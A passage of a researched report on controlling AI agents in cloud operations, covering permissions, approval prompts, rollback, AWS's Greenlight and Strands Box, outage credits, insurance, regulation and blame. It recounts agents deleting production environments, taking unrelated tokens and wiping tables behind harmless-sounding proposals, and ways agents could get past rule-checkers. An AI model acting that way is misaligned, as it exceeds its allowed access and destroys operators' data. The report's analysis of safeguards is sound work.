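The railway could also start the agent in a temporary session of the engineer's role, with a session policy that leaves out deletion. This would prevent the agent from deleting anything without removing the engineer's right to delete.

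An agent with a narrower role can still do damage. It may find another credential, as the PocketOS agent did when it took a token from an unrelated file. It may also have permission to start a program with wider rights than its own. If Quinn is right that Kiro deleted the environment through CloudFormation, AWS would have had to check both what the agent could do directly and what CloudFormation could do on its behalf. Even an agent that can only restart servers can disrupt service by restarting the wrong one at peak load.

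### Inherited permissions and separate identities

AWS has described two ways to decide whose permissions an agent should use. In one, covered by Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026), the agent carries the identity of the person who made the request, and each database or document store checks what that person may see. A sales employee cannot use the agent to read finance records, even if hidden text in a document tricks the agent into requesting them.

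A rule that stops an agent from exceeding its user's permissions would not have stopped the December deletion, because the engineer's own permissions were already too broad. On 23 November 2026, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, set a stricter standard, writing that an agent should inherit at most an employee's permissions and that many jobs would call for fewer, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026).

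The following week, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which gives agents their own identities. IAM (Identity and Access Management) is AWS's permission system. According to Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*, this replaces the practice of having agents work with a human employee's permissions. ITPro adds that it extends to sub-agents, which an agent starts for parts of a task. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes what is probably the same product, without naming it. AWS can distinguish between agents that share a role, and customers can write different rules for each agent and see in CloudTrail which one did what.

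The preview covers agents on two AWS services, Elastic Kubernetes Service and Bedrock AgentCore. It does not seem to cover agents that run on an engineer's laptop, such as the version of Kiro for code editors.

A separate identity for the agent would help settle disputes like the one over Kiro, because the log would record whether the engineer or the agent had sent the command. But it would not by itself stop an agent from deleting anything it has permission to delete.

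Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, said at the conference where AWS announced the product that an agent "should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions" (Albertson, 2026, *Agents at the center*). Yet in September AWS had already introduced a simpler sign-up for new customers in which coding agents set up access between services automatically. An AWS architect who tried it had a working web service within minutes without writing a permission rule. Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026) advises reviewers of such accounts to check the permissions and not assume that a person chose them. The feature is hard to reconcile with Rungta's rule, although AWS designed it for small new projects.

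### Why asking first does not replace a limit

Amazon defended Kiro partly by saying that it asks for authorisation by default. The program that runs the agent displays this prompt, and a user can switch it off. AWS separately enforces the permissions of the role the agent is using when a request arrives, whether or not the engineer approved the action.

Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) reports that many coding agents now run in what AWS calls "YOLO mode", where no person reviews each action. Vendors also encourage long unattended runs, when no one is there to answer an approval prompt. Amazon's *The first three frontier agents revolutionize how you build* (2025) advertised agents, including one from Kiro, that work "for hours or days without constant intervention".

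Even a careful reviewer sees only what the approval prompt shows. The agent that emptied a Supabase customer's tables had proposed a comparison, which sounds harmless. The command would have failed, whatever it was called, if the database login had lacked permission to empty tables.

AWS's Kiro agent was supposed to leave merging to a developer, but in December 2025 AWS still recommended settings that prevent the agent from pushing code directly to sensitive branches (separate versions of the code), according to The Register's *AWS admits AI coding tools cause problems*. That same month, Amazon wrote that "even with careful prompting, agents make real-world mistakes that can have serious consequences".

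An approval prompt is most useful for an action that the agent's role has to allow. If an operations agent sometimes needs to delete a broken server, no permission rule can block foolish deletions while allowing sensible ones, so a person's judgement is the main check left.

### What the other safeguards catch and miss

How much two-person approval protects against depends on what the second person is asked to approve. Amazon's new rule covers access to production, so if a reviewer grants an hour's access to repair Cost Explorer and the agent proposes a deletion forty minutes later, the reviewer may never see that command. Requiring approval for each command would close this gap, but it would send many more requests to reviewers who already tend to approve out of habit.

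A separate confirmation for deletion is narrower. The railway might require anyone who deletes an environment to type its full name, which catches people who have confused the live app with a test copy. An agent can type the name just as easily, so the confirmation has to reach a human by a route the agent does not control. The confirmation also misses commands that destroy data without deleting anything by name, such as one that empties a database but leaves it in place. With a waiting period, like the 48 hours that PocketOS's hosting company now applies to programs, nobody needs to spot the mistake in advance.

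Staged release reduces the harm from a bad change. Suppose the railway takes 200,000 bookings an hour and releases a version that breaks all of them. Its engineers need half an hour to notice and withdraw it. If every passenger has the new version, 100,000 bookings fail, compared with 1,000 if only 1 per cent have it. Similarly, a 1 per cent first stage would have cut the number of orders Amazon lost on 2 March from about 120,000 to about 1,200, provided that the change could go out in stages and engineers noticed the fault just as quickly.

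A small first stage may miss a fault because it produces less evidence. If a fault spoils one booking in 10,000, a 1 per cent stage handling 2,000 bookings an hour will have one failure every five hours on average, compared with 20 an hour after full release. Faults that appear only under heavy load can also go unnoticed, as the one in Microsoft's gateway did. Some actions, such as deleting a shared database, cannot be staged at all because they affect every user at once.

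With automatic rollback, a program monitors the error rate and restores the previous version when errors pass a set level. This saves the minutes people would spend deciding. But the program reacts only to what it measures, and an app that shows wrong delivery times may register no errors, although Amazon's did. Like the undo rule in STRATUS, rollback also can't restore data without a copy.

Backups don't prevent deletions, but they largely determine how long the damage lasts. The credential that can delete the original must not be able to delete the backup, or one command may remove both, as happened at PocketOS. Even a safe backup lacks any data added since it was made. If the railway copies its database every six hours and loses it at a random moment, it will lose three hours of bookings on average, or 600,000 bookings at its usual rate.

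An agent can also try its repair on an isolated copy first. In December 2026 AWS previewed a feature of its Aurora database that gives agents separate versions of a production database, with sensitive data masked, according to MarketBeat (2026). A trial on a copy would reveal that a command wipes tables. The trial offers little protection if the agent also has the address and password of the live database and confuses that database with the copy.

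Finally, a company can cut an agent off. Delta Air Lines' chief architect said at the AWS conference that the airline had built a switch that blocks traffic to an agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold. This could end a long series of bad actions, but a single bad action may finish before the switch takes effect. Stopping an agent halfway through a repair can also leave a system worse off than finishing the repair or never starting it.

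The table applies these safeguards to four incidents. "Unclear" means that too little is public to judge.

| Safeguard | Kiro deletion, December 2025 | Amazon store, 2 March 2026 | Amazon store, 5 March 2026 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower role for the agent | Yes, if it excluded deletion | No: a person made the change | Unclear: no agent reported | Yes, if the token could not delete volumes |
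| Two-person approval | Perhaps | Perhaps: both people might have trusted the same wiki | Perhaps, if nobody could bypass it | Probably: nobody had asked for a deletion |
| Confirmation for deletion | Unclear: the engineer may have approved it | No: the fault was wrong advice | Unclear | Probably |
| Staged release | Probably not | Probably a smaller outage | Unclear | No |
| Automatic rollback | Unclear | Perhaps a shorter outage | Unclear | No |
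| Backups under another credential | Unclear | No | Unclear | A much shorter outage, if the company could restore them itself |
| Isolated copy | Unclear | Perhaps, if tests covered delivery times | Unclear | No: the agent was already working in a test copy |
| Switch to cut off the agent | Probably too late | No | Unclear: no agent reported | No: the deletion took nine seconds |

The column for 5 March is mostly blank because the published accounts of Amazon's documents do not describe the change. In December, better backups might have helped almost as much as a role with fewer permissions, but only if engineers spent most of the recovery restoring data.

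### AWS's new checks on agents

An ordinary role allows or denies each request regardless of what the agent did before. Some sensible rules depend on the agent's earlier actions, and AWS has spent the past year building a second layer of checks to enforce such rules.

Amazon's Policy in Bedrock AgentCore checks an agent's actions against rules outside the agent's own code, such as one that blocks refunds above $1,000. The policy feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Relevant News for Ireland* (2026). In October AWS released Strands Box, a free sandbox that confines an agent on a Mac and keeps one history of its actions. Its rules can let the agent publish code only after the tests have passed, or stop it from sending web requests once it has read a customer's files. Strands Box also gives the agent a placeholder instead of a real key, and inserts the real key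 as the request leaves. If PocketOS had stored its token this way, the agent would have found only a placeholder in the file, but PocketOS would still have needed a rule to stop the agent from using the placeholder for a deletion.

Greenlight, which AWS put into preview in December 2026, is meant to make such rules easier to write and check. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes the process. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of what its agents have done. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning, which works out by logic what follows from a set of rules, to find contradictions and unintended routes to a resource. Before approving a rule, staff can see which past actions it would have blocked. Once the rules are approved, a separate program checks each of the agent's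 tool calls and blocks any that break a rule. The agent cannot edit the rules, and it can use only the tools and network addresses the company has allowed.

AWS claims much more for it. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports Garman as saying that the mathematics leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". Shawn Bice, an AWS vice-president, was more careful, saying that the service should be able to verify every combination of an agent's actions "within a specified model", according to UA.News' *Amazon’s AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents*.

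Bice's qualification matters because a proof covers only the rules as written. Suppose the railway's manager wants agents never to destroy passenger data, and the language model turns this into a rule against deleting any database labelled "production". Greenlight could prove that no agent can break that rule, but an agent could still empty the tables inside a production database or delete an unlabelled one. The person approving the rule has to notice this gap, so hurried review is again a problem, although reading a rule once is far less work than reading every command.

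Garman also argued that an agent with a 0.1 per cent chance of error at each step has about a 35 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. The correct figure is nearer 37 per cent, but his point holds if the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the task. However, Greenlight removes only the errors that break a rule, and an agent may set a database's connection limit too high while following every rule it was given.

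The checks can also contain faults. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who wrote about the design of Strands Box, acknowledged that it depends on more code than simpler kinds of isolation and that a bug in this code could let an agent get past the rules. The agent also bypasses the rule-checker and its history when it uses files that a user has given it direct access to.

The third December product, AWS Ops Agent, is already on general sale. MarketBeat reports that the agent reviews changes before they reach production and helps resolve faults afterwards. Its predecessor had offered a preview of such reviews since June, according to TechTarget's *AWS AI Agents hone DevSecOps chops amid GitHub troubles*. In July AWS published three worked examples in which the older agent found a firewall fault and recommended a repair (Help Net Security, *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall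 incidents*, 2026). AWS chose the faults, so the examples show how the agent works but not how many dangerous changes its reviews would catch.

#### The lack of independent tests

Customers have used the permission rules for years, and any customer can test one by sending a forbidden request and watching AWS refuse it. There is much less evidence that the December products work. TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* (2026) quotes AWS as saying that agents with Greenlight "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks", but nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of it. Delta helped AWS develop the service, and many of the other companies named in the coverage only plan to use it.

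Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that customers need ways to check such controls for themselves when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agents and the controls. In a useful test, ordinary engineers would write rules in plain English, and testers would replay the commands that destroyed data in known incidents. The testers would then count how many of those commands got through and how many legitimate repairs the rules blocked.

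#### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's counterpart to Ops Agent is Azure SRE Agent. Google Cloud and Microsoft's GitHub also offer agents that find security flaws, fix them and check the fix, according to an IDC analyst quoted by TechTarget. She said vendors across the field are moving in this direction.

Microsoft and Google have also long had basic permission controls. An Azure administrator can lock a resource to prevent its deletion until somebody removes the lock, and a deny policy in Google Cloud overrides permissions granted elsewhere. Both work much like an explicit denial in AWS. Garman's claim that nothing else resembles Greenlight is harder to assess, because there seems to be no independent comparison of the three companies' controls on agents.

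When a company uses several clouds, a rule in AWS does not restrict what an agent with an Azure password can do in Azure. Van der Hout said that large businesses will need to govern such agents together, and that she did not think the industry had fully solved this.

### When safeguards lengthen an outage

Each of these controls takes time to set up, and some also slow repairs. Expansión's *Limitar los agentes de IA las haría inservibles* (2026) reports that Julia White, AWS's marketing chief, believes companies unsure of their agents have lost part of the benefit by keeping people in processes they had meant to automate. She was promoting a product meant to remove those people, but the loss she described is real.

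The drawback of requiring a second approval is greatest in an emergency. Suppose the railway makes 50 urgent repairs a year while ticket sales are down, and a second approval adds ten minutes to each, for a total of 500 extra minutes without ticket sales. Suppose also that, without the approval, one repair in 200 would cause a 13-hour outage. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of these would save the railway an average of 156 minutes a year, so the rule would increase its total outage time.

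Approval saves time only if:

delay per repair < chance of a disastrous repair × share that reviewers catch × length of the resulting outage

With these invented numbers, the limit is about three minutes. If the railway requires approval only for destructive commands, and those come up in five of the 50 repairs, including all the disastrous ones, the delays total 50 minutes and the savings remain 156 minutes. The case for approval is stronger when a mistake could permanently destroy data, because restoring the service wouldn't bring the data back.

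Narrow roles cause a different kind of delay. Someone has to work out in advance which permissions each program needs, and a missing one may be discovered only when the agent has found a fault and AWS refuses the repair. AWS's free tool IAM Policy Autopilot reads an application's code and drafts a policy from the AWS functions the code uses. S&P Global (2026) expects it to reduce the time developers spend on permissions. The tool suits the ticket app, which makes the same few requests all day. Writing a policy for an operations agent is harder because nobody knows which repair it will need to make next.

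Some safeguards can cause an outage. AWS's new sign-up includes a monthly spending limit, and AWS pauses a paid project when it reaches that limit. This protects a customer from an agent that starts a thousand servers by mistake. It could also take down a small shop's website on its busiest day, because the extra visitors use up the budget.

Companies often keep an emergency role with wide permissions for urgent repairs. An engineer can use it immediately for a short time, and its use alerts colleagues. If agents can use the role too, their ordinary limits disappear during an outage, when a destructive repair is most tempting. Otherwise, a person has to type the riskiest commands under pressure, and people make mistakes too. In 2017, an S3 engineer who was following an established procedure by hand removed too many servers.

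## Who must report, compensate and answer for an outage

After an outage, customers may want an explanation, compensation, and a fix that prevents another one. Separate rules govern each. A customer's contract may entitle it to a discount on its cloud bill but not to an explanation of what went wrong. A regulator may receive a full explanation and never share it with the customer. An AI tool's involvement makes almost no difference to the discount, but it could matter a great deal in court.

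### What a service credit pays

Cloud providers usually promise that a service will work for a certain share of each month. If it does not, the customer can claim a service credit, a discount on that service's bill. Microsoft's service-level agreement of 1 December 2025 sets the credit for Exchange Online at 25 per cent of the monthly fee if uptime falls below 99.9 per cent, 50 per cent if below 99 per cent, and 100 per cent if below 95 per cent (Microsoft, 2025).

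The November 2026 outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, or 1,430 minutes, and a 30-day month has 43,200:

uptime = (43,200 − 1,430) ÷ 43,200 = 96.7 per cent

A company that pays $10,000 a month for Exchange Online could therefore claim a $5,000 credit if all its staff lost email throughout the outage. Microsoft counts downtime minutes for each user, so if only a quarter of the staff lost email, uptime would be about 99.2 per cent and the credit would be $2,500.

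Other accounts of the outage use different start and end points. CafeF's *Sự cố Microsoft 365* (2026) gives 18 hours for the worst phase and 38 for the whole incident. Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones por la caída* (2026) cites a count of about 30 hours, and the law firm Bracewell's *You Haven’t Got Mail* (2026) gives roughly 36.

| Downtime for every user | Uptime | Credit on a $10,000 fee |
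|---|---|---|
| 18 hours | 97.5% | $5,000 |
| 23 hours 50 minutes | 96.7% | $5,000 |
| 30 hours | 95.8% | $5,000 |
| 36 hours | 95.0% | $5,000 |
| 38 hours | 94.7% | $10,000 |

The credit doubles only after 36 hours of downtime. A customer among the last to get email back might have reason to dispute the final hour, but the agreement counts only downtime for that customer's own users.

To receive this money, the customer has to send Microsoft the times, the errors, and the number and location of affected users. For a November outage, the deadline is 31 December. Microsoft also states that its outage notices do not confirm that it owes a credit. Credits depend on how one service performed in one month, so even a very poor quarter across Microsoft 365 may lead to no payment. Microsoft reported 99.526 per cent uptime across Microsoft 365 in early 2026, the lowest figure since 2013 according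 to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Quarterly Uptime Number Sinks to New Low* (2026), but that average did not in itself entitle any customer to a credit.

The agreement makes credits the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy" for poor availability, so it gives customers no way to force Microsoft to fix the underlying fault. It also rules out compensation for lost revenue. Crayon, which resells Microsoft's services, tells customers in *Claiming SLA Credit for Microsoft Service Outages* that it will not consider requests for anything beyond credits.

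AWS and Google also pay credits on a sliding scale. For 96.7 per cent uptime on rented servers, customers have traditionally received a 30 per cent credit from AWS and 25 per cent from Google. For claims that credits do not settle, all three companies' standard contracts have generally capped liability at about a year's fees for the service concerned, which is $120,000 in our example. Large customers can negotiate better terms.

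#### Whether an AI tool changes the credit

Microsoft's agreement lists 14 kinds of problem for which the company owes no credit, and none mentions AI. If one of Microsoft's own agents had caused the November outage, customers would have received the same credit as for a software defect.

AI is more likely to matter when the customer is the one using it. The exclusions cover faulty instructions, failures that result from the actions of the customer's "employees, agents, contractors, or vendors", and downtime from operations the customer starts, such as a restart. "Agents" here almost certainly means people or firms that act for the customer. But if the railway's coding agent deletes its database, Microsoft could probably rely on one of the other exclusions.

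Responsibility is harder to assign when the provider sells the agent. Suppose Azure SRE Agent proposes restarting the ticket app's servers, an engineer at the railway clicks "approve", and the app stays down all afternoon. Microsoft could argue that the railway started the restart. The railway could reply that it only accepted advice from a Microsoft product. The general terms do not address this case. Such cases will become more common as providers sell more agents that can make changes.

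### Estimates of the total and insured loss

The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated total losses from the Microsoft outage at about $7 billion, according to International Business Times Australia. The rating firm Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses at $300 million to $500 million, or 4 to 7 per cent of that total. Financial Express (2026) rightly warns against treating the insured figure as the whole economic cost.

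CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, expected the insured loss to be less than $100 million and set a cautious upper limit of $350 million, while a co-founder of its competitor Kovrr suggested it could reach $700 million. Both made these estimates before most customers could have filed a claim. For comparison, *Understanding insured losses from the October AWS cloud outage* (Ali, 2025) estimated the US insured loss from that AWS failure at only $22 million.

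The $7 billion loss is a worldwide figure, so a $5,000 credit to one customer should be compared with that customer's share of it. Spread over Microsoft's 450 million paid business subscriptions, the loss is about $16 each. If a subscription costs $20 a month (an invented price), a $10,000 monthly bill covers 500 people, whose average share of the loss would be about $7,800. A $5,000 credit would cover nearly two-thirds of that.

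In practice the credit would usually cover much less, because it applies only to the fee for the service that failed. If email makes up a quarter of the bill, the company gets $1,250. Losses also vary widely. Most offices just had a slow day, but Andrea DeField, a partner at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, pointed out that lawyers and accountants who missed deadlines could face claims from their own clients. A patient whose operation was cancelled has no contract with Microsoft, so they get no credit.

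Insurance covers some of these losses, but many policies were a poor fit for this outage. Some pay only after a malicious attack, which this outage was not. Such a policy would probably not pay for an outage caused by an AI agent's mistake either, like the Kiro deletion. Other policies have a waiting period, which the reinsurance broker Marsh Re put at four hours for small companies and 12 or more for large ones. The customer must then prove lost income or extra costs, and a sale delayed from Thursday to Monday may not count.

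Poor reporting makes such risks harder to insure. Deloitte India lists inconsistent incident reports among the main obstacles to pricing cyber insurance, according to Business Today's *One cyberattack, thousands of claims* (2026). If reports do not record whether an AI tool contributed, insurers cannot work out whether companies that rely on agents should pay more.

### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

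The best current test of whether a supplier must pay more than its contract promises is Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against the security company CrowdStrike, which does not involve AI. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence, meaning carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025).

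The judge relied on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on one computer, as quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. She had to decide only whether the allegation, if true, would support a claim. CrowdStrike disputes the allegation. CrowdStrike and Microsoft also blame Delta's slow recovery on its old computer systems, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

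Press accounts disagree about how much of Delta's lawsuit survived. ch-aviation reported that everything could proceed except two claims that Delta had withdrawn, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reported that the judge had thrown out the fraud and product liability claims. In a filing for the quarter to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) told investors that the judge had partly granted its request for dismissal, which fits the second account somewhat better. Both press accounts say the gross negligence claim survived. Discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents, was still under way.

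Delta may gain little even if it wins. AirlineGeeks reported that its contract and Georgia law both cap the damages. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and security executive, told Security Management that with caps like these, a customer can win in court and still spend more on the case than it recovers.

People further from the contract have had less success in court. In May 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of airline passengers' suit against CrowdStrike. The trial judge had ruled that federal airline law blocked their claims, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. One passenger has asked the US Supreme Court to take the case (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*). Delta's passengers can, however, pursue some claims against Delta (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT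 Outage Suit*), so an airline can owe money for a failure that began with its supplier.

Suppliers sometimes pay without a court judgment. United Airlines received money from CrowdStrike and is now in a dispute with an insurer over how to count it, according to View from the Wing's *United Wants Insurance To Reimburse Miles And Vouchers From CrowdStrike Outage*. CrowdStrike described its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and expects its own insurance to cover them.

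If an AI agent caused a similar disaster, this kind of claim would depend on the company's precautions. A customer's lawyers could cite AWS's warning about Kiro to argue that AWS knew of the danger and still let its engineers use the agent with excessive permissions. AWS could cite its approval prompts in its defense.

Discovery in a lawsuit might also force AWS to hand over the prompts, session logs and permissions that would settle much of the dispute about Kiro. But someone would first have to lose enough money to make suing worthwhile, which is unlikely when the failed service only displays bills. Many cases settle before trial, and courts often let companies keep sensitive documents from the public.

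### What providers must tell regulators

The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity covers accidents as well as attacks. A 2024 EU regulation sets the thresholds at which cloud providers must report an incident. A provider must report if a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. It must also report if availability is limited for more than an hour for over 5 per cent of the service's EU users or over a million of them, whichever is fewer.

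Microsoft's outage far exceeded these thresholds. A 13-hour failure of Cost Explorer in an EU region would probably have been reportable too, if regulators treated Cost Explorer as a separate service, because the 30-minute rule applies regardless of a service's importance.

| Rules | Who reports | Main deadlines | What the report must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, EU | The cloud provider | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | Likely root cause, effects and remedies |
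| Digital Operational Resilience Act, EU | The bank or other financial firm | First notice within 24 hours of detection, final report about a month later | Type of root cause, effects and remedies |
| Critical third-party regime, UK | A provider that the Treasury has designated | First notice as soon as practicable, then updates and a final report | Cause, effects and lessons |
| National incident-reporting measures, China | The network's operator | One to four hours for most operators in serious cases, full review within 30 days | Cause, responsibility and remedies |

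None of these rules specifically requires the reporter to disclose that an AI tool was involved. Under NIS2, AWS could name a misconfigured role as the root cause and omit Kiro without obviously breaking the rule, because the directive requires a likely root cause, not every contributing factor. Regulators can ask follow-up questions, but they need some reason to ask about AI. They also do not normally publish the reports.

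The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to report outages, though they often know only what their provider has told them. The reporting form lists causes such as human error, process failure and system failure, and a bank could reasonably choose any of these if its provider's AI agent had deleted an environment. In November 2025, EU supervisors designated AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft as critical providers, which allows the supervisors to oversee them directly, inspect them and recommend changes.

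British regulators have had similar rules since January 2025, but the rules apply only to providers that the Treasury has designated, and it had designated none by the end of 2025. A designated provider must also inform the financial firms affected by an incident, which gives these customers a better right to an explanation than an ordinary cloud contract does.

Chinese regulators treat two local companies, Sinnet and NWCD, as the operators of AWS's Beijing and Ningxia regions. One of them would therefore probably have had to report the December interruption, even if an AWS engineer had started Kiro. But China grades incidents by the harm they do, and a broken billing page was very likely too minor to report. China's rules, unlike the European ones, require reports to say who was responsible.

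These regimes also give regulators some power over how providers correct problems. Under NIS2, a national authority can order a large cloud provider to fix its weaknesses and can fine it up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. By contrast, nobody outside Amazon appears to have been responsible for checking whether the store's 90-day reset worked.

### The EU's AI and product liability laws

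Under the EU AI Act, makers of "high-risk" systems will have to keep logs, provide for human oversight and report serious incidents. EU lawmakers have postponed most of these duties to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, which can include cloud computing.

That seems to describe an operations agent, but the Act defines safety components narrowly, as systems that protect people, property or the infrastructure's physical integrity. Its explanatory text gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Kiro writes software and DevOps Agent investigates faults, so neither would normally qualify, though an agent that managed a data centre's cooling might.

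Even for a high-risk system, an outage is a reportable serious incident only if it causes harm such as injury, serious property damage, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A 24-hour email failure is serious, but a provider could argue that it was reversible because it ended.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, a court can presume that the product was defective.

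The directive covers injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people do not use for professional purposes, unless they can restore the data for free. It does not cover lost business income, and companies cannot claim under it, so PocketOS would get nothing for its customers' rental records. The developer whose agent emptied a personal website in July 2026 suffered the kind of loss the directive covers, but too early for it to apply. A patient who suffered lasting harm because defective software delayed an operation could also claim, and the software's maker could not rely on a liability cap in the hospital's contract.

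The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Businesses that lose money because of someone else's agent can rely only on their contracts and ordinary national law.

### Blame inside the company

The laws above deal with companies, but inside a company the blame often falls on one engineer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this risk in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, despite having had only limited control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

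Amazon's "user error" explanation of the Kiro deletion resembles this pattern, though how closely depends on how much control the engineer had. If the engineer knowingly approved the deletion, it would be wrong to excuse a careless decision just because Kiro proposed it.

Amazon did not name the engineer, and its remedies were company-wide. Blaming "user error" can therefore protect a product's image even if no individual suffers for it. Conversely, a manager who cut too many reviewers might prefer to blame an agent because it cannot dispute the claim.

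Many software companies try to avoid scapegoating through blameless reviews. John Allspaw, then a senior engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, made an influential case for them in 2012, arguing that engineers who fear punishment will hide details that colleagues need to prevent the next failure. Reviewers should therefore ask why a decision made sense to the engineer at the time, and assume that most people were trying to do their job well.

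This argument is stronger when AI tools are involved, because investigators often learn about a chatbot's bad advice only if the engineer mentions it. An engineer who expects to be fired for trusting the chatbot has good reason to keep quiet, and one whose manager tracks weekly AI use may also be reluctant to criticise the tool.

In a blameless review, a company can protect the engineer and still make a named executive responsible for narrowing the agent's permissions by a certain date. To spare people embarrassment, the review can omit their names while still identifying the tool (such as Kiro), the model and the commands it ran. Critics worry that if no individual is at fault, nobody will have to change anything, which is a fair concern when a review ends with general advice to be careful.

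### When the provider investigates itself

Amazon investigated the December interruption and told the public that AI was not to blame, but it has a conflict of interest because it makes and sells Kiro and pressed its engineers to use AI every week. Microsoft has a similar conflict because Lamanna, who published its explanation of the November outage, is also responsible for its agents.

Because a company that investigates its own outage has a conflict of interest, readers cannot tell whether a finding of "not AI" is honest or just convenient. The finding may still be true, and nobody understands these systems as well as the engineers who built them. An outsider would need weeks to learn what they already know.

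One precedent for outside investigation is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's examination of how hackers entered Exchange Online accounts in 2023. In its 2024 report, the board, a group of government officials and industry experts, criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate public statement about the likely root cause uncorrected for months. Microsoft amended the statement after the board repeatedly asked about it. The case shows that a company's own account can be wrong and that outside questions can get it corrected, although it concerned an attack rather than an outage and had no connection with AI agents. The US government dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

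Providers have good reasons to keep some records confidential. A detailed report could show attackers how a control plane works and which safety checks failed. Session logs may contain customers' data. Lawyers can quote a frank admission in a lawsuit, so a company that expects its records to be published may write less down, and its engineers would then learn less from the failure.

These reasons justify withholding full logs from the public, but they are much weaker grounds for withholding the logs from a regulator or an investigator bound to secrecy. They hardly apply to publishing a single sentence on whether an AI tool gave advice, wrote code or ran a command, because an attacker would learn very little from it.

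Aviation offers a model for publishing findings while encouraging witnesses to be candid. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents without assigning legal liability, and US law bars its official reports from evidence in suits for damages. A cloud equivalent could receive prompts, logs and permissions in confidence and publish a list of contributing factors. Providers' engineers could contribute their knowledge without controlling the conclusions, as airlines and aircraft makers do in the board's investigations.

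Such a body could manage its workload if it investigated only large outages. An outside tracker cited by Financial Express counted 18 major outages at AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare between January and 10 November 2026. It labels one of them "software bug or automation failure", which could mean either a faulty script or an agent's mistake, and an investigator with access to the logs could tell which.

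But a threshold based only on size would exclude the Kiro deletion. Aviation authorities also collect confidential reports of near misses, because minor events can reveal a danger before it causes a crash. A cloud investigator could likewise require a short confidential report whenever an agent deletes or disables something in production against its operator's wishes, even if customers barely notice. Providers would object to the paperwork, and the objection would be reasonable if the rule covered every failed restart. Limiting the rule to destructive actions would keep the number of reports down, but companies would still decide whether an action had gone against their operators' wishes.
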